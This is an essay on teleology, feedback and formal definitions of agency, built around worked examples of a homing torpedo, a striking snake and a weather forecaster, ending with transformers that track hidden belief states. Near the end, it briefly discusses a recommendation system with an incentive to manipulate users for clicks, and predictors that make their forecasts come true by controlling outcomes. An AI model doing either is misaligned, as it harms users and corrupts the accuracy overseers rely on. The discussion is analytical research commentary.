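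An ordinary clock fails at the third step because its movement is orderly but not directed towards a final condition. The daily clock in a cell is harder to classify. After an experimenter shifts the light cycle, it returns to a fixed offset from dawn. That is a definite correlation in time with another event, so its resetting might count as purposeful by this definition.

The paper is inconsistent about the fourth step. Shortly before introducing the snake, Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct it at some time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, suggests that they use "feedback" in two ways. On this reading, a signal from the goal starts any purposeful act, but signals keep modifying the act only in teleological behaviour. This fits the snake,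 which sees the frog before it strikes, but not another of their examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a shining object although the machine cannot detect light. The person who aimed the machine saw the object, but the machine never receives a signal from the object.

### A torpedo chasing a ship

Suppose a ship steams in a straight line at 10 metres a second. A torpedo starts 1,500 metres away, at right angles to the ship's course, and travels at 20 metres a second. It always heads directly towards the sound of the ship.

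Let V be the torpedo's speed, v the ship's speed and R the distance between them. Let X be how far the ship is ahead of the torpedo, measured along the ship's course, and φ the angle between their headings. With a prime for a rate of change,

R′ = v cos φ − V  X′ = v − V cos φ.

Multiplying the first equation by V and the second by v, then adding them, cancels the terms that contain φ:

(VR + vX)′ = −(V² − v²).

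So VR + vX falls at a constant rate, here 300 per second. It starts at 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 and reaches zero when the torpedo hits the ship, after 100 seconds.

For comparison, an officer aims two torpedoes that cannot detect sound, one at the ship's position at launch and the other at the point where the torpedo would meet the ship if the ship held its course. The table also shows what happens if the ship reverses direction after 40 seconds. For a miss, it gives the distance between the torpedo and the ship when the torpedo crosses the ship's line of travel.

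| Torpedo | Ship holds its course | Ship reverses after 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the ship's starting position | Misses by 750 m | Misses by 50 m |
| Aimed ahead of the ship | Hits after 87 seconds | Misses by 932 m |
| Homing | Hits after 100 seconds | Hits after 82 seconds |

The torpedo aimed ahead of the ship resembles the snake because it depends on information that someone gathered before launch. It takes a straight path, so it arrives sooner than the homing torpedo if the ship moves as the officer expected, but if the ship does something else, only the homing torpedo hits.

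The homing torpedo is in a feedback loop, but the ship is not part of it. The torpedo's heading changes its position, its position changes the direction from which the sound arrives, and that direction changes its heading. Suppose the target is a small boat that stays at anchor with its engine running, and a current pushes the torpedo 30 metres sideways when it is 300 metres from the boat. The sound now comes from about 6 degrees to one side, and the torpedo turns towards it. A torpedo that could not detect sound would keep its old heading and miss by 30 metres.

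A system can therefore use feedback through its own position even when the target influences it and it does not influence the target. Here the source is the ship, and the plant is the torpedo's position relative to the ship. The torpedo can change this relative position by moving itself, so it can regulate its distance from a ship that it does not affect. Its explosion does affect the ship, but only after the steering has ended. If the crew hear the torpedo and turn away, the torpedo is also influencing the ship's course, which adds a second feedback loop, but the torpedo still steers by the same rule.

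During a strike, the snake has no feedback loop with the frog. Like the heater that measures only the weather, it acts on a measurement but doesn't measure the result in time to use it. A snake that misses may strike again, so there can be a loop from one strike to the next.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee success either. Let e be a torpedo's sideways error from a stationary target, and suppose that at each step it moves ke towards the target, so the next error is (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, the error halves each time, but if k is 2.5, an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and the torpedo swings ever further from side to side. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand shakes more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared these movements to the swings of an unstable feedback loop, and suggested that the cerebellum's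 main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

### Signals from the goal without a loop

A signal from the goal can guide behaviour continuously without forming a loop. Imagine two solar panels that turn to face the sun. The first carries its own light sensor. The second gets the sun's direction from a sensor on a separate mast, so it uses feedforward control, like the weather-reading heater. Both receive signals from the sun all day. If the motors slip by 5 degrees, the first panel turns back, while the second stays 5 degrees off.

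Rosenblueth and colleagues describe feedback in two ways. Both panels have feedback if it requires only that signals from the goal modify behaviour, but only the panel with its own sensor has it if the remaining error must control the motor. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor restated the stricter idea as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A feedback account of agency needs this kind of closed causal loop, although the panel's loop does not include the sun.

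### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor thought the classification much too loose. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, he noted, a motionless object with moving things around it is behaving. He also complained that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", though their definition of a goal depends on it. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends with an object in some relation to something. A firework that lands on a roof supplies its own energy and reaches a definite position relative to the roof, but nobody would say the roof was its goal.

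Goals that don't exist pose a further difficulty. Someone may hunt for a pin in a room that contains no pins. The search has a purpose, but no signal can come from a missing pin, and the search cannot end in a correlation with it. The example comes from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who used it in 1918. Nahas connects it with Taylor's objection to treating goals as objects in the environment. Perry answered that the pin relates to the search as a key that nobody has cut relates to the lock it would fit.

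Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They insisted that an observer should be able to recognise a purpose from the act alone, without speculating about the structure of whatever is acting. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes one of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism with suitable sensors steers the car.

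The car is a good answer to the view that only a living thing could behave purposefully. It doesn't help with the missing pin, because the man is really there. But a feedback account can handle the missing pin if the loop doesn't have to pass through the goal. A person who opens a drawer and finds no pin moves on to the next drawer. The signals that guide the search come from the places already searched, so the loop connects the searcher and the room, and the pin matters only because finding it would end the search.

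A torpedo can also home in on a ship that isn't there. Navies tow noise-makers behind ships as decoys, and a torpedo that detects one steers towards it as it would towards a ship.

Taylor was not satisfied and proposed that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. The missing pin is no problem for this account, since one can believe in a pin that doesn't exist. The account also doesn't require feedback, so a strike could be as purposeful as a chase. But it doesn't provide what Rosenblueth and Wiener most wanted, a test that an observer can apply to behaviour without first deciding which things have beliefs.

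### Controlling what one perceives

A torpedo that follows a decoy seems to be regulating the direction of a sound rather than its distance from a ship. The American control theorist William Powers built a theory of behaviour on this idea, claiming that organisms act to control their perceptions. In 1978 he placed the 1943 paper between the extremes of B. F. Skinner, who attributed the apparent spontaneity of behaviour to forces acting on a mechanism, and Abraham Maslow, who wrote about people's higher motives.

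In the simplest version, p is a perception, r is the value at which the organism tries to keep it, o is the effect of the organism's actions and d is a disturbance. Once things have settled,

p = o + d  o = G(r − p),

where G is the strength of the response. Together these give

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G).

Suppose a driver is trying to keep a car in the middle of its lane in a crosswind, with r = 0, the wind's push d = 10 and G = 99. The car ends up 0.1 off centre, a small remaining error like the one in proportional control of a heated room. The steering contributes −9.9, which almost exactly cancels the wind's push, although the driver may not feel the wind.

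Powers also proposed finding out what a system is controlling by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the system opposes the change. This method partly answers Taylor's doubt that anyone can identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without bringing in human purposes. The torpedo changes course if an experimenter moves the noise-maker, but not if the experimenter moves a silent ship.

Powers considers the loop essential because controlling a perception means acting on it and responding to the result. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, likewise treats organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs, and argues that one-way explanations, from an earlier cause to a later movement, do not apply to them. But the loop only has to connect the organism to its own perception. Powers's equations don't require the output o to affect the disturbance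 d, so his account allows for disturbances whose source the organism cannot affect.

The snake is a harder case for Powers because it cannot control its view of the frog during the strike. A follower of Powers could say that the snake is controlling something that changes more slowly, such as whether it has food in its mouth, and that one strike is a single output in that loop. This explains why a snake that misses tries again, but not how it can aim its first strike well.

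### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock hold that a goal-directed thing is directed from outside, by a larger "field" that it moves within. The sound around a ship can be a field for a torpedo, and the chemicals that spread from food can be one for a bacterium. McShea looks for two signs of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means returning to a course after an error, and plasticity means finding the same course from different starting points. A field can explain both because it is still there when the thing strays. The thing doesn't have to affect the field, so it can have a goal even when the influence runs only one way.

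The snake's strike shows plasticity, since a snake can hit frogs from many starting positions, but it lacks persistence, since the snake doesn't correct its path if the frog jumps. This also affects a common defence of such theories, which is that a system that misses its goal was still directed at it because it would have reached the goal under slightly different conditions. Those conditions can include a push at almost any point on the torpedo's way, but for the snake they can include only a different position of the frog before the strike, not a change during it.

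Homing still requires a feedback loop, even with the field. A torpedo with a jammed rudder is surrounded by the same sound as a working one, but it goes straight on. The working torpedo can correct an error only because its position affects the sound it detects. Persistence in McShea and Babcock's sense therefore seems to depend on the loop that the pursuit calculation describes. Their dispute with Powers is partly about whether the field or the mechanism explains more of the result.

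Their two signs are also easy to satisfy. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push and reaches it from any starting point, and its effect on the earth's gravity is negligible. The 1943 classification excludes the marble because gravity supplies the energy. Rosenblueth and Wiener weakened the case for this exclusion in their reply by allowing that passive behaviour can be purposeful, and they gave a compass needle as one example. The earth's magnetic field turns the needle, the needle's angle determines how hard the field turns it next, and the needle has no noticeable effect on the earth.

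### Selection as a slower loop

If a strike is too fast for feedback to guide it, the feedback loop may lie in the snake's evolutionary past. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, argued that natural selection accounts for the existence of end-directed structures and processes in organisms. Snakes with poor aim caught fewer frogs and left fewer young, so the results of earlier strikes affected how later generations struck. The same kind of loop produced the cyanobacteria's clocks. Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of representation similarly draw on past consequences.

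According to Nahas, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that natural selection creates and modifies a genetic program over many generations, and that an organism's cells follow this program during its life. In 1974, Mayr defined goal-directed processes in biology as those that owe their direction to such a program. A program can direct a snake's strike from start to finish, even if the snake receives no signal along the way.

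Over many generations, the loop may include the source. Snakes that catch the slowest frogs leave faster ones to breed, so snakes affect what later frogs are like. The daily clock cannot affect the sun in this way.

But selection cannot correct a strike that has already begun, just as it cannot reset the clock in an individual cell. If the frog jumps, the snake misses, even if its ancestors' strikes usually hit. Engineers may provide a similar slow feedback loop for a torpedo without acoustic sensors by studying each test run and adjusting the next torpedo. Rosenblueth and colleagues would still have called each run non-teleological. Selection helps explain why the snake aims as it does, but it doesn't put the strike under feedback control.

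In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain purpose and error without appealing to evolutionary selection. They start from an organism's goals and its present ways of sensing and moving, and treat failure as a breakdown in the coordination among them. Their main case is a well-known mistake by infants, who often reach for a toy where they have repeatedly found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. On this kind of account, a missed strike could be an error because it disrupts the snake's feeding, regardless of the snake's evolutionary history.

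### Whether the agent must change its coupling

Rosenblueth and colleagues called target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. He argued that a torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, whereas an organism has its own goal of staying alive, because it must keep exchanging material and energy with its surroundings or die. Nahas agrees with Jonas and adds that a machine's purpose presupposes an agent who made or used it.

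Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built a related idea into a definition of agency in 2009. They require three things of an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
- **Asymmetry.** The system modulates its coupling with the environment, meaning that it changes the way in which the two affect each other.
- **Normativity.** The system does so in relation to a norm of its own, such as staying alive, which it can fail to meet.

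To meet the asymmetry condition, a system must do more than affect its environment. A steam engine drives the arms of a disconnected governor, but this doesn't change how the arms and the engine are connected. An agent also doesn't have to affect the source of an influence. An animal that closes its eyes or walks into the shade changes how sunlight affects it without changing the sun.

The snake meets all three conditions, although its strike has no feedback from the frog. It maintains its own body, and by striking when the frog comes within reach, it goes from seeing the frog to touching it. A successful strike provides a meal that helps keep the snake alive. The torpedo arguably meets the asymmetry condition too, because turning changes which sounds its sensors pick up. But it doesn't build or maintain itself, and a successful attack destroys it. The 1943 paper reserves the word "teleological"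 for behaviour like the torpedo's. Under the 2009 definition, the snake is an agent and the torpedo is a device.

The asymmetry condition is difficult to apply by itself because it depends on how one describes the system. If the direction of the torpedo's sensors counts as part of its connection with the ship, each turn modulates the coupling. If that direction counts as part of the torpedo's state, the law that relates state to sound never changes, and the torpedo modulates nothing. A snake's strike can be described in the same two ways. The case for calling the snake an agent is stronger than the case for the torpedo, mainly because the snake keeps itself alive and would do so even if its prey never reacted to it.

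## A weather forecaster whose forecasts change nothing

The 2009 definition of agency counts a striking snake as an agent largely because the snake keeps itself alive. Several newer definitions leave out life and use only probabilities or causal graphs. They are exact enough to work out for a very small system, and they differ on what one-way influence rules out.

Suppose that each day is wet or dry with equal probability, whatever happened the day before. Every morning a forecaster announces "wet" or "dry", and is right on 90% of wet days and 90% of dry days. Hearing the forecast reduces a person's uncertainty about the day's weather from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the forecast carries 0.531 bits of information about the weather.

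In the first version of the example, nobody hears the forecast. In the second, the forecast controls a greenhouse valve. A forecast of "dry" opens the valve and leaves the soil damp, while "wet" keeps it closed and leaves the soil dry. The crop does well if it gets water on dry, sunny days and none on wet, dull ones. The weather is the source in both versions, and the forecaster never affects it.

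### What the forecaster can change

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later surroundings. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the measure to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues and gives it, for a single action, as

E = max I(A; S′ | S)

where A is the action, S the present state and S′ the next state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the system could choose its actions.

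The forecaster has zero empowerment over the weather in both versions, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. Its empowerment over the soil is zero in the first version and 1 bit in the second, where two possible forecasts lead to two different states of the soil.

This 1 bit does not depend on the forecaster's accuracy, because a forecaster with broken instruments could make the soil damp or dry just as easily. It does depend on the greenhouse roof. In an open field, rain would make the soil damp on half the days whether or not the valve was open, so damp soil would be weaker evidence of what the forecaster had announced. If the forecaster chose its announcements without regard to the weather, its empowerment over the soil would be at most 0.322 bits.

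### Influence in both directions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, compare empowerment with plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They build both measures from directed information. For two series of signals, X and Y, this is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the number of bits of information that X's values so far provide about Y's next value, given Y's past. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, and empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations.

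One of their examples is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse can respond to the light but can't change it. In each room after that, the lever works on a larger share of pulls, until in the last room it controls the light completely. Plasticity is greatest in the first room and empowerment in the last.

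The unheard forecaster is like a mouse in the first room. Suppose its instruments are always right, but it misreports one reading in ten at random. Its plasticity is then 0.531 bits a day and its empowerment is zero. If the errors were in the instruments instead, and the forecaster repeated every reading faithfully, its plasticity would be 1 bit a day, but its forecasts would carry only 0.531 bits about the weather. Plasticity measures how much the agent's observations influence what it does, and those observations can differ from their source.

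In the second version, empowerment as Abel and colleagues define it is still zero, because it counts only effects that the agent can observe. The forecaster changes the soil but cannot sense the change. The table shows the result of giving it a moisture sensor, for forecasters that misreport different shares of their readings.

| Share of readings reported correctly | Plasticity (bits a day) | Empowerment (bits a day) |
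|---|---|---|
| 50% (random guesses) | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The two columns add up to 1 because directed information obeys a conservation law. The mutual information between observations and actions is the sum of the directed information in each direction, and a choice between two forecasts can carry at most 1 bit a day. Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. The empowerment is low in the last row because anyone who has seen a faultless forecaster's reading already knows what the valve will do, so the moisture sensor adds no information.

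This calculation gives a perfectly reliable irrigation controller no empowerment over its soil, which seems wrong. It treats the forecaster's actual policy as the only possible one. Abel and colleagues also allow a set of possible policies and take the largest empowerment that any policy in the set gives. If the set includes every policy, empowerment over the soil is 1 bit in all three rows, because it now measures what the forecaster could do with its valve rather than what it does.

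Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both greater than zero. By this criterion, the unheard forecaster is not an agent, however well it follows the weather. The irrigating forecaster with a moisture sensor is an agent, provided that it makes some errors or that other policies count as possible for it.

Oddly, this proposal implies that the greenhouse and the weather together count as an agent whenever the forecaster does. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that its plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, so if the forecaster meets both conditions, the greenhouse and the weather together do too. The criterion can identify pairs of systems that influence each other, but not which member of a pair is the agent.

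Very regular sources also pose a difficulty. If wet and dry days alternated without exception, the forecaster's plasticity would be zero even if it responded to every reading, because the readings would contain no new information. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic environment has this effect. A cell's daily clock would likewise have zero plasticity under a perfectly regular sun, although an experimenter could still reset the clock by shifting the light. To count that response, one has to describe the light as something that might shift at random.

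### Goals within the forecaster's reach

Someone might say the forecaster's goal is to be right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check such claims. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that one may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and it measures how much the attribution helps.

1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function, a number for each outcome.
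2. For each level of success the system could have, find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system really does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of someone who thinks the system chooses completely at random. The improvement is the system's goal-directedness.

Suppose that a scorekeeper gives the forecaster a point for each correct forecast. The best predictive policy is one that is right 90% of the time. Its improvement over a coin toss is

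0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.531 bits.

For comparison, MacDermott and colleagues calculate a value of 0.28 bits for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese on 80% of trials. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the mouse can see it, so the structure is the same as the forecaster's. The mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese, but not where the cheese is.

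The measure is always zero for goals that the system cannot affect. If the utility function gives a point for each dry day, every policy earns the same number of points on average, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the forecasts. One-way influence from the weather therefore rules out goal-directedness towards the weather, but not towards the forecaster's score, for which the measure is 0.531 bits.

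In the greenhouse, the answer also depends on the goal. The forecaster has 0.531 bits of goal-directedness towards the health of the crop, since the crop does well exactly when the forecast is right. It has full empowerment over the soil, but zero goal-directedness towards any goal that concerns only the soil, such as keeping it damp. This is because the valve is open on half the days, as it would be if someone tossed a coin.

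Goal-directedness towards the score and information about the weather are different quantities, and both are 0.531 bits here only because wet and dry days are equally likely. In a desert where nine days in ten are dry, a forecaster with no instruments could announce "dry" every day and be right 90% of the time. No other policy open to it does as well, so its goal-directedness would be 1 bit, the maximum, even though its forecasts would carry no information about the weather.

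The measure also gives 0.531 bits to a forecaster that is wrong 90% of the time, because a system that reliably avoids a good score is as predictable as one that reliably gets it. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest that anyone who finds it unnatural can add a minus sign. The wrong forecaster's announcements do carry 0.531 bits of information about the weather, since reversing them gives forecasts that are right 90% of the time.

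It is harder to decide whether the unheard forecaster can have a goal. Even without a scorekeeper, each forecast is right or wrong, and a different forecast would have changed whether it was right. If a modeller includes "the forecast matches the weather" as a variable, the forecaster affects that variable and gets its 0.531 bits. But including such a variable would also make a barometer in an empty house goal-directed about matching the air pressure. MacDermott and colleagues describe pursuing goals as having a particular causal effect on the environment, and it is doubtful that a match nothing registers counts as an effect. With a scorekeeper, the forecast at least helps to cause a mark on paper.

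### Whether the forecaster would adapt

A system can accidentally behave as if it had a goal. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce its definition, under which something is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

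To make its definition testable, "Discovering Agents" separates variables from mechanisms. A variable is something like a mouse's position on a given trial, and its mechanism is the rule that determines it. In the paper's example, a mouse on icy ground chooses left or right and goes the way it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change a mechanism by putting the cheese mostly on the left, or by making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the mouse can learn about the change over repeated trials, it will change its rule for choosing.

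In the second part of the test, the experimenter cuts off all the effects of the system's choices and checks whether its policy still responds to the change. If it does, those effects weren't the reason the system adapted.

This second part matters for the unheard forecaster. Suppose that an automatic process keeps adjusting the forecaster's instruments to the climate. The forecaster's rule then adapts to changes in the weather, but this doesn't depend on its forecasts having any effects, and they have none. So the forecaster isn't an agent under this definition. One-way influence allows a system to adapt to its source, but not to the consequences of its own outputs.

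Suppose someone rewires the greenhouse so that "dry" closes the valve. A forecaster with fixed rules goes on forecasting as before and the crop suffers, so it isn't an agent either, although it still controls the valve. Kenton and colleagues say the same of an ordinary thermostat. If the heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it.

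They make the same distinction in machine learning. A training process that rewards certain outcomes is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy usually isn't, since nothing changes it after training. Similarly, if the scorekeeper starts to reward wrong forecasts, a forecaster that is still learning from its score will learn to reverse its announcements, while one that has stopped learning will keep losing points. The forecaster that is still learning is an agent whose goal is its score, even though it has no more influence over the weather than the other.

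Here is how the three definitions classify the forecaster. The middle column is the first version with a scorekeeper added.

| | Unheard | Scored | Irrigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the weather | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Empowerment over the soil (all policies) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Goal-directed towards the weather? | No | No | No |
| Goal-directed towards the score or crop? | Neither exists | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
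| Agent for Kenton and colleagues, frozen? | No | No | No |
| Agent for Kenton and colleagues, in training? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent for Abel and colleagues? | No | If it observes its score | If it senses the soil |

The definitions all require influence on something, but it need not be the weather. For a scored forecaster, influence on its score is enough. The definitions differ most over the frozen forecaster, which MacDermott and colleagues would say has a goal, based on its behaviour alone.

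### When a forecast makes itself true

Kenton and colleagues analyse actor–critic learning, which resembles a scored forecaster but has a feedback loop. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the other, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. Training rewards the critic only for accuracy, and their test identifies it as an agent with accuracy as its goal. But the critic's estimates determine what the actor does, so they influence the reward they are supposed to predict. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram that doesn't represent the actor as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

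A similar loop appears in the greenhouse if the forecaster has to predict the soil instead of the weather. If the forecast "damp" opens the valve, a forecaster that announces "damp" every day is always right, even though it has no information about the weather. Every forecast is wrong if the wiring is reversed so that "damp" closes the valve.

A score is evidence of tracking only if influence runs one way, so that the forecast can't affect the weather. When wet and dry days are equally likely and the forecast can't affect them, the only way to do better than a coin toss is to have information about the day's weather. If the forecast can affect what it predicts, a perfect score may show only that the forecaster controls the outcome.

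It can be hard to tell whether such a loop is absent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, to stop the system from manipulating users. In a diagram of a single recommendation, the user's reaction has no path to the reward. But if the designers built the user model from data on how past users reacted to recommendations, those reactions shape the reward, and through it the system's policy. The diagram doesn't show this loop because it leaves out how the designers obtained the model.

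### Bets on a source that nobody can change

Richens and colleagues prove that agents competent at many goals must contain a world model. Their agents steer an environment into desired states, but the proof requires less than that. The theorem may therefore be relevant to the forecaster, who can't steer the weather.

A forecaster has little to model if each day's weather is independent of other days' weather, so suppose instead that rain follows a dry day with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number could recover it from a competent forecaster as follows.

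1. Offer the forecaster two ways to succeed. It can announce "A" now, and succeed if rain follows at most k of the next ten dry days. Or it can announce "B" now, and succeed if rain follows more than k of them.
2. Repeat the offer for every k from 0 to 10 and note which announcement the forecaster makes.
3. Find the value of k at which it switches from "B" to "A", and divide by ten.

| k | Chance of at most k | Better announcement |
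|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | B |
| 1 | 15% | B |
| 2 | 38% | B |
| 3 | 65% | A |
| 4 | 85% | A |

A perfect forecaster switches at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate, 0.3. The theorem's error bound also covers imperfect forecasters. For n dry days and a true probability P, the bound given earlier becomes √(P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ))), where δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0, the estimate must be within 0.14 of the truth with ten days and within 0.014 with a thousand. If the forecaster need only do half as well as the best agent, it could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so ten days would give an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

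The procedure doesn't require the forecaster to affect the weather. In the original proof, the goals also specify which action the agent must take on each dry day, because the chance of rain might depend on it. The forecaster's actions don't change that chance, so the first announcement is only a bet. The formal assumptions include a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and the existence of some sequence of actions that leads from any state to any other. Weather that changes between wet and dry by itself meets this last requirement. Richens and colleagues don't discuss environments in which actions have no effect, but their definitions don't exclude them.

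The forecaster must still affect whether it succeeds, which it does here by choosing its bet. Suppose the goal were only that rain should follow at most three dry days out of ten. Every policy would then have the same 65% chance of success, so every forecaster would count as perfectly competent, including one that knew nothing. Competence at a goal is evidence of a model only if the system could have failed by choosing differently. MacDermott and colleagues place the same condition on goals, proposition by proposition.

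The theorem also requires more of the forecaster than the original example does. In the example, the forecaster makes one announcement a day about that day's weather and doesn't accept new goals. A single bet about tomorrow would reveal only whether it treats rain as more or less likely than not. The experimenter gets an exact probability by varying k, much as the frost heater had to store an exact probability because the price of heat varied.

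The 0.531 bits are information about the weather on a particular day. The theorem instead recovers the rule by which the weather changes, which a forecaster could know without any instruments. For a source that moves through a fixed cycle, each P is 0 or 1, and the bound gives an error of exactly zero. Anyone who could bet competently on the phases of the sun's daily cycle would therefore have to know their order perfectly.

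Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The agents' actions affected their environment, so the experiment doesn't test the case of the powerless forecaster.

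The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. The forecaster with faulty instruments breaks the first assumption, and the one that misreports at random breaks the second. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to both cases. Agents that randomise must still have learned a representation of their environment, but the model an experimenter can extract from them is less accurate.

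Even then, it is the experimenter who works out the model from the forecaster's choices. Richens and colleagues caution that their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. One has to look at a predictor's internal states to find out whether it contains a model.

### Networks that learn only to predict

A neural network in training can be a real version of the scored forecaster. Researchers generate long sequences of symbols, or tokens, from a hidden source and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the network's internal connections according to its errors, but its predictions never change the sequences.

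The ideal predictor of such a source keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and the tokens are instrument readings that are right 90% of the time. After one "wet" reading, the belief that it is wet rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Before the next reading, it falls to 0.74, because the weather may have changed. A second "wet" reading would then raise it to 0.96, while a "dry" reading instead would lower it to 0.24.

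*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the general rule. Write the belief as a row of numbers η. Each token x has its own matrix T(x), which combines the chance of producing x with the chances of moving between hidden states. The new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise from all possible sequences can form an intricate pattern.

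Shai and colleagues looked for that pattern inside transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They recorded the network's internal activity at every position in the sequences and searched for a two-dimensional view of it that matched the ideal beliefs. For a source called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the network's activity closely resembled it. The match was better in networks that predicted better.

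So a network can learn from a source it never influences and come to follow that source's hidden state. The activity also responds to each new token, so it tracks the source in the sense used here and doesn't merely correspond to it. But a researcher may be able to read out a pattern that the network doesn't use. Richens and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, the researcher's read-out or the two combined.

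Another objection is that the source was artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden source produced the network's entire language, which is very different from learning English. Transformers can keep belief states, but they may not do so for ordinary text.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) answers part of this objection with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had already been trained. The experimenters gave it sequences from several hidden sources, with no explanation or further training. They could then read the ideal beliefs from its internal activity much more accurately than random or shuffled beliefs. A read-out fitted to one version of a source also worked for similar versions but did poorly on dissimilar ones. The sequences were still artificial, but the model had been trained on other data.

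The same experiments weaken the best-known evidence from 2024, the fractal found with the Mess3 source. A network that predicts the next token has to represent that token's probabilities, and these may be enough to work out the whole belief. For most of the sources, the model's activity gave a better estimate of the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could, so the model must have represented more than those probabilities. Mess3 was the exception, so a network trained on it could show the right fractal merely because it represents the next-token probabilities.

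The model's connections stayed fixed throughout these tests, so Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent. It is close to the frozen forecaster because it updates its state with every token according to a fixed rule.

A predictor can have no effect on its source even when the source itself contains feedback. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes transformers that learned to predict the joint record of two agents acting on each other. Its main mathematical result is that beliefs about the two agents stay independent as the record unfolds if they start out independent. A predictor can therefore store a separate belief about each agent instead of one for every combination of their states. If each agent has three hidden states, this takes six numbers instead of nine. The transformers' activity did show separate beliefs about the two agents. The agents affect each other, but the transformers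 only read the record, and their predictions reach neither agent.

The one-way arrangement ends when someone uses such a network to write. The hidden source that it learned to follow no longer supplies the tokens. Instead, each token the network produces becomes part of its next input. Its outputs therefore influence its later observations, so it can have empowerment by Abel and colleagues' measure.
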